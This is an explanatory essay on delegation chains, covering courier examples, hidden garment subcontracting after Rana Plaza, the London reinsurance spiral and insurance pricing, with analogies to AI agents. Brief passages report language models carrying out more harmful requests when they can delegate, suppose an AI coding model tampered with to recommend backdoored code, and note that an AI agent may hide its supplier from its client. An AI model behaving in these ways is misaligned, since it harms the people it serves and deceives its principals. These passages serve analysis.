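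The example exaggerates the harm if the intermediaries earn their 20%. They may find the customers, lend the equipment or arrange the insurance, and a small firm might have no work without them. The client may also pay for the extra layers. If good performers were scarce and wouldn't work for less than $550, the price at the top of the longest chain would have to rise to about $1,343. A principal who wants safe work therefore needs to know whether the amount that reaches the performer is enough to pay for it, not only how many layers the chain has.

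### Blame and lost business

Xavier can lose customers as well as money. In the example with two couriers, he had $400 at stake and chose the cheap courier, because he prefers the careful one only when he has more than $500 at stake. If losing a gem would also cost him $300 in future business from Alice, he has $700 at stake and chooses the careful courier.

This depends on Alice blaming him. He might tell her that it was all Bob's fault and that he has already got rid of Bob. If she accepts this excuse and stays, he keeps the $300. If he thinks the chance of this is more than two in three, his expected loss from her leaving is less than $100, and he goes back to the cheap courier. For software, *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the language models tested carried out more harmful requests when one model could delegate to another, partly because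 the delegating model seemed to act as though it had passed on the responsibility.

When people work together repeatedly, the best time to reward care may also differ along the chain. Gryglewicz and Mayer (2023), in *Dynamic Contracting with Intermediation*, model private equity funds, which invest other people's money in companies and help run them. Under the best contracts in their model, the fund's incentives are strongest after the company has done badly, while the company manager's are strongest after it has done well. If the same is true of couriers, Alice should be slow to drop Xavier after a bad month, as long as he stands to gain from putting things right.

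A laboratory experiment can measure how readily people accept an excuse like Xavier's. One player could divide some money unfairly, either directly or through a go-between, and the player who got less could pay to fine either of them. If the first player were fined less when he used a go-between, he would have shifted some of the blame.

That would be useful evidence about Alice's temper and about whether Xavier should fear losing her business, but much weaker evidence about his contract. The players choose a fine afterward, based on how they feel, and strangers who meet once in a laboratory have no future business to lose. Xavier agreed to his debt before he hired anybody, and he owes Alice $1,000 for the gem even if she agrees that Bob was entirely to blame.

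## Whether a principal needs to know who does the work

If Xavier has to pay Alice for a lost gem no matter who was carrying it, she may feel that she doesn't need to know the courier's name. In many chains, she would struggle to learn it anyway.

Alice has no contract with Bob, so he sends her no invoice and has no reason to introduce himself. Xavier has a reason not to introduce them. He charges Alice $100 and pays Bob $50, so if the two met, Alice could offer Bob $75 and each would be $25 better off without Xavier. Tomašev and colleagues note that an AI agent may likewise have a reason to keep its client from knowing who its supplier is.

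The performer can also change at short notice. *Remienda tu cadena de suministro y evita que se desgaste tu marca* (Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, Caro and Lane, 2022) describes a buyer for an American clothing brand whose foreign supplier calls to ask whether it can subcontract her T-shirts, because the factory making them has just received a large order for swimwear. Another supplier might subcontract the shirts without telling her, even if its contract forbade this, because she might say no.

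Software chains can change from one job to the next. A program that scans photographs may call a face-recognition service only when it finds a face, and that service has suppliers of its own. The company running the program knows which services it calls and perhaps which ones those call, but little beyond that. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the point past which a party can't see. The maker of the face-recognition service likewise may not know whether its customer is sorting holiday photos or watching employees.

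### Where factories really made the clothes

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were being made there said they hadn't placed orders with any of its factories. Afterwards, a company in Asia that matches clothing buyers with factories began recording how often its customers' orders ended up at unexpected factories. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) analyses those records.

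The company kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. It also sent an employee to check each order during production, and a factory that had subcontracted the order would tell the employee where to go. Buyers generally allowed subcontracting but expected to hear about it. The factories told them only when the subcontractor was on the approved list, so the buyers didn't hear about the cases that should have worried them. After the collapse, the company's staff began recording when factories used unlisted subcontractors. They didn't tell the factories about the records, and the company didn't penalise anybody.

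The records cover 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The factories sent 36.4% of the orders to subcontractors that weren't on the list.

| How often the factory did this | Factories | Share of all orders | Share of their orders sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 128 | 35.6% | None |
| Sometimes | 72 | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Always | 26 | 6.4% | 100% |

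The rate was 54.5% in Vietnam and 48% in China, but only 0.15% in Bangladesh, where factories may have been especially cautious so soon after the collapse.

The strongest predictor was whether the factory had sent out its previous order. If it had, it was 31 percentage points more likely to send out the next. A factory with too much work for its machines will probably still have too much when the next order arrives. It may also send out related orders together, such as the same shirt in two colours. The data can't separate these explanations.

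Price mattered less. If a buyer paid 25% less than the factory usually got for that kind of garment, the factory was 3.3 percentage points more likely to send the order out. It was about eight points less likely to do so if the buyer was a well-known brand. Factories were more likely to send out orders with plenty of time left than rush orders. Caro and colleagues suggest that the orders with more time were mostly for plain garments, which small workshops can make.

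They also tested whether a buyer could have predicted which orders would be subcontracted. A simple model that used only the order's details, such as its price, size and deadline, was right between 51% and 67% of the time, only a few percentage points better than assuming that no factory would ever subcontract. Adding each factory's past behaviour raised the accuracy to between 82% and 85%. In one test of this fuller model, factories subcontracted about 394 of every 1,000 orders. The model flagged 311 of them, missed 83 and wrongly flagged 65 others. A version that used the outcome of the factory's previous order was right at least 92% of the time, but a buyer would rarely have such recent information.

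The data come from one company, which mostly served lesser-known North American brands, and Caro and colleagues don't claim that the figures hold for the whole industry. An order sent to an unlisted workshop also doesn't prove that anybody was in danger, because a safe workshop may be unlisted if it found the approval process too cumbersome.

The study suggests that a principal can learn a lot about hidden performers from the delegate she already deals with. A buyer can know that a factory sends out half its orders without knowing which workshops receive them. But somebody had to visit the workshops to discover this, and the factories gave out the addresses because they faced no penalty for it. If buyers had used the records to cancel contracts, some factories would probably have started lying. Caro and colleagues cite a model by Plambeck and Taylor in which extra audits can lead a supplier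 to put more effort into hiding its subcontracting than into avoiding it.

### When the name is worth nothing

If Xavier can pay in full for a lost gem and Alice would be just as happy with the money, he already has a reason to use a careful courier. If checking on Bob, the courier, cost $15 and cut the expected loss by $20, it would be worth doing, but Xavier would get the whole benefit. Alice would be $15 worse off if she paid for the check, so knowing Bob's name wouldn't change anything she does.

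Disclosure can also do harm. If customers could demand Xavier's list of couriers and then hire them directly, he would have little reason to spend time finding good ones.

This argument holds only if Xavier can make good the loss, and some losses are too large or too personal for that. In 2020, the Sunday Times reported that workers making clothes for the fashion brand Boohoo were earning less than the minimum wage in cramped conditions. Boohoo said the factory wasn't a direct supplier, but it still lost about $2 billion in market value, according to *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, Caro and Lane, 2021). No workshop could have repaid that, and the extra link evidently didn't reassure investors. European clinics and banks can't rely on the argument where the law requires them to identify their subcontractors.

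### Two managers and one courier

Knowing who does the work can be valuable even when the managers are honest and competent. Suppose Alice will lose $100,000 unless a signed document reaches a buyer by Friday. She sends one copy through Xavier and, for another $100, a second copy through Yolanda. Each manager fails 3% of the time. If they fail independently, both copies are lost only 0.09% of the time, for an expected loss of $90. With one copy, the expected loss would be $3,000, so the second copy seems well worth $100.

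But both managers have hired Bob, who puts the two envelopes in the same bag. He loses the bag, and both copies with it, 3% of the time. Alice's expected cost is still $3,000, about 33 times what she thought, and she has wasted $100. She couldn't have discovered this from the managers' records, because each manager does fail 3% of the time.

She doesn't have to be sure that they share a courier for the question to be worth asking. If she thinks there is a 10% chance, her expected cost is $381:

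(10% × $3,000) + (90% × $90) = $381

Suppose she asks and, if the answer is yes, replaces Yolanda with an equally good manager who uses someone else. This lowers the expected cost to $90, so an honest answer is worth up to $291 to her.

A shared courier also reduces what Alice can recover. Suppose she instead sends two $1,000 gems, one through each manager. Each manager has $500 and each courier has $200. If two different couriers lose the gems, she recovers $700 for each and is $600 short. If Bob loses both, his $200 has to cover two claims, and she is $800 short.

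However, couriers with different names aren't necessarily independent. Yolanda may use Rob, who borrows Bob's van. Two AI agents from different companies may run on the same underlying model or rent computers from the same cloud provider. Tomašev and colleagues warn that depending on a few models could create a single point of failure. Alice needs to know whether one event could stop both deliveries, and she can't tell that from the couriers' names alone.

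### The London reinsurance spiral

A chain can lead back to the principal, as many London insurers discovered in the late 1980s. An insurer with a large risk usually reinsures part of it with other insurers, which may in turn reinsure part of what they took on. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the buyer bears its own losses up to a fixed amount (its retention), and the reinsurer pays anything above that up to a limit.

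Bain (1999), in *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*, gives an example in which passing on risk works well. European reinsurers pass some of their windstorm risk to Japanese reinsurers and accept some Japanese windstorm risk in return. A storm in one place doesn't make a storm in the other more likely, so the exchange spreads the risk. But if the Japanese firms pass the European risk back, the European firms bear much of the cost of a European storm after all.

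In a simple example, two insurers, East and West, each keep the first $10 million of their own claims from any one event and buy $40 million of cover above that from the other. An oil platform that East has insured explodes, at a cost of $30 million.

| Step | East's total claims received | West's total claims received |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's owner claims $30 million from East | $30m | None |
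| East keeps $10 million and claims $20 million from West | $30m | $20m |
| West keeps $10 million and claims $10 million from East | $40m | $20m |
| East claims that $10 million from West | $40m | $30m |
| West claims it back from East | $50m | $30m |
| East claims it from West again, using up its cover | $50m | $40m |
| West claims it back, and East has to keep it | $60m | $40m |

East had enough cover for a $50 million loss, but a $30 million loss exhausted it. East received $60 million of claims and recovered $40 million, so it lost $20 million, twice what it had meant to risk. West lost $10 million. Together, the two firms handled $100 million of claims from a $30 million loss.

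East and West had planned to bear only $20 million between them, so buying more cover from each other would only have passed the last $10 million back and forth for longer. The extra loss falls on whoever runs out of cover first. If West had bought only $20 million of cover, it would have lost $20 million and East $10 million, even though East had insured the platform.

In 1988, a disaster destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform. According to one source that Bain cites, the resulting claims were about ten times the insured losses. Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates insure risks, bore an estimated 55% of the total loss. An earlier study had estimated that Lloyd's would bear about 15% of the losses from a major American storm.

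The spiral also undermined the way insurers set prices. They bought cover in layers, and the top layers were normally cheap because only a very large loss should reach them. In the example, East's top layer covers claims between $40 million and $50 million, and a $30 million loss uses it up. Bain argues that if firms pass their claims on in full, the top layers should cost as much as the lower ones. To estimate the chance of a claim on any layer, an insurer would have needed to know who had reinsured whom throughout the spiral. Some large reinsurance companies generally refused this business because they couldn't get this information.

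According to *The Spiral in the Catastrophe Retrocessional Market* (1991), people in the market began to notice the spiral after Hurricane Alicia in 1983. But Bain quotes a finding that some specialists still hadn't heard of it in 1987, and that even those who worked in the business didn't fully understand it.

Several major catastrophes between 1987 and 1990 also contributed to the losses, and one actuary put the chance of a year worse than 1989 at 1 in 125. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* also blames insurers for misjudging their exposure, failing to buy enough cover for risks they knew about, and charging irrational prices. By one estimate, certain Lloyd's syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on this kind of business between 1989 and 1992. Bell's *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* calls the unwinding of the spiral a key factor in the crisis at Lloyd's in the early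 1990s.

The argument that a principal need not know who does the work depends on somebody guaranteeing payment. At Lloyd's, the market as a whole guaranteed each syndicate's policies, so customers had little reason to check whether a particular syndicate could pay. Bain argues in *Moral Hazard and Guarantee Arrangements* that this guarantee helped syndicates with too little capital take on too much catastrophe business at too low a price.

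### Charging for a chain nobody has mapped

An insurer that can't see a chain can charge more for covering it. Gooen's *Delegation Accounting* calls the extra charge a "complexity tax". Carol quoted Alice $45,000 to cover an expected loss of $5,000, and most of that quote is the tax. At Alice's score of 20, the margin of error on the expected loss is 640%, so her true exposure could be as high as $37,000, which is still less than Carol's premium.

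Alice can reduce the premium by making the business easier to understand. If she documented who reports to whom, gave each courier his own vehicle, dropped contractors with ties to competitors, removed a layer of management and made clear who was in charge of what, her score would fall to about 5 and Carol would charge around $8,000.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Complexity Pricing* gives different figures for the same score, and the difference is large if the premium for a simple business is $5,000. Its main formula grows exponentially and produces a margin of 1,900% at 20 points, while a rougher rule on the same page multiplies the simple premium by at least 15.

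| Rule at a score of 20 | Amount for a $5,000 expected loss |
|---|---|
| Margin of 640% | Up to $37,000 |
| Multiplier of at least 15 | At least $75,000 |
| Margin of 1,900% | Up to $100,000 |

Gooen acknowledges that the exponential formula needs empirical validation, so none of these figures could justify a real premium.

Competitors could also undercut an insurer who charges this much just because a chain is hard to understand. Suppose Carol insures 100 businesses like Alice's. She can't tell which are dangerous, but their expected losses average $5,000 a year. At $45,000 each, she would collect $4.5 million a year and expect to pay out $500,000. A competitor could charge $7,000 each, take all her customers and still expect to make $200,000 before expenses. Carol can tolerate misjudging individual chains if her mistakes cancel out.

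Carol's errors in estimating the risk of each chain won't cancel out if all 100 chains end with Bob. They also won't cancel out if her customers know more about their couriers than she does, because those with the worst couriers will be the keenest to buy insurance. Either situation would justify a much higher premium than a long but ordinary chain of managers would.

### Limits when nobody knows the probability

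The reinsurer Gen Re recommends that insurers use a policy's wording, rather than its price, to deal with losses whose probability nobody can estimate. In its hypothetical example, an insurer sells 10,000 cyber policies that each pay up to $2 million. It charges an average of $15,000 per policy and collects $150 million a year. Ordinary incidents, such as a ransomware infection on one customer's network, cost the insurer about $50 million a year, which it can estimate from its own records.

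But 4,000 of the customers have programmers who use the same AI coding assistant. If somebody tampered with the underlying model so that it recommended code with a hidden backdoor, all 4,000 could claim at once, for up to $8 billion. No insurer has past events of this kind to estimate the probability from.

The insurer can instead cap what it pays each customer at $100,000 for losses that come from a shared software supplier. The most it can then lose through the coding assistant is $400 million, whatever the probability. Adding the $50 million of ordinary losses brings the total to 300% of its premiums. Many reinsurance contracts for this business stop paying at around 300%, so the insurer has a reason to keep its losses below that level.

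This method needs a map of which customers use which suppliers, but not a probability. Without the map, the insurer has to assume that all 10,000 customers could claim together, which raises its maximum loss in a single event to $1 billion. If the map leaves out a supplier that 7,000 customers share, the real maximum is $700 million, not $400 million.

The cap also leaves customers with the rest of the loss. If each of the 4,000 customers lost $2 million, together they would bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion total. The cap keeps the insurer solvent, but a customer who bought the policy to protect against this sort of disaster would get very little.

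Alice could set similar limits on her managers. If she uses three and never leaves more than $5,000 of gems with any one of them, she can't lose more than $15,000 at once. To be sure that a single accident would cost her no more than $5,000, she also needs to know that the three don't all use Bob.

### Reports passed up the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose a compromise that would give Alice evidence about Bob's work without making her supervise him. Applied to the gem, it would work like this:

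1. Xavier monitors Bob and checks the result.
2. He writes a summary, adds a digital signature and sends it to Alice with Bob's own signed statement.
3. Alice checks Xavier's own work, then checks that the signed records show he verified Bob's.

In their example, the summary marks a subtask as complete, gives it a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing time it took. In a longer chain, each intermediary would summarize the work of the link below it in the same way.

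A valid signature shows that somebody with Xavier's digital key approved that exact text and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful in a dispute, because Xavier can't easily deny having vouched for Bob. But the signature doesn't prove that the text is true.

Suppose a $5 check by Xavier would cut Bob's failure rate from 3% to about 0.6%. If Xavier signs without checking, the rate stays at 3%, but Alice gets the same report either way.

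Alice could encourage Xavier to check Bob's work by repeating some of the checks herself. Suppose she repeats one in twenty and can always tell when Xavier skipped one. Skipping a check saves him $5 and gives him a 5% chance of being caught, so he will make the check only if he stands to lose more than $100 by being caught. But Alice can't repeat a check without access to Bob's work, and if she has that access, she probably knows who Bob is.

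Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify Xavier's monitoring instead. Certification would show that he has a good procedure, but not that he followed it on a particular job. The problem grows as the chain gets longer. If each of three intermediaries makes 90% of the checks it signs for, independently of the others, all three checks take place on only 73% of jobs.

For some computing tasks, Alice can verify the calculation without relying on Xavier. The performer can give her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. The proof doesn't show that the program was suitable or the data accurate, and Bob can't produce one to show that he kept a gem dry. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can add delay and cost, so Alice might want them only for important jobs.

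Signed reports don't necessarily reveal that two managers are using the same performer either. If Xavier and Yolanda send only their own summaries, Alice can't tell that both are describing Bob's work. If they attach his signed statements, she may recognise the signature, but only if he uses the same identity with both managers. Tomašev and colleagues list fake identities among the threats to these systems, because one party could pose as many.

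Alice could ask Xavier and Yolanda to give their couriers' names to someone they both trust, who would tell her only whether the same person was on both lists. She would then know whether one courier was carrying both her copies, and neither manager would have to worry about her hiring Bob directly.
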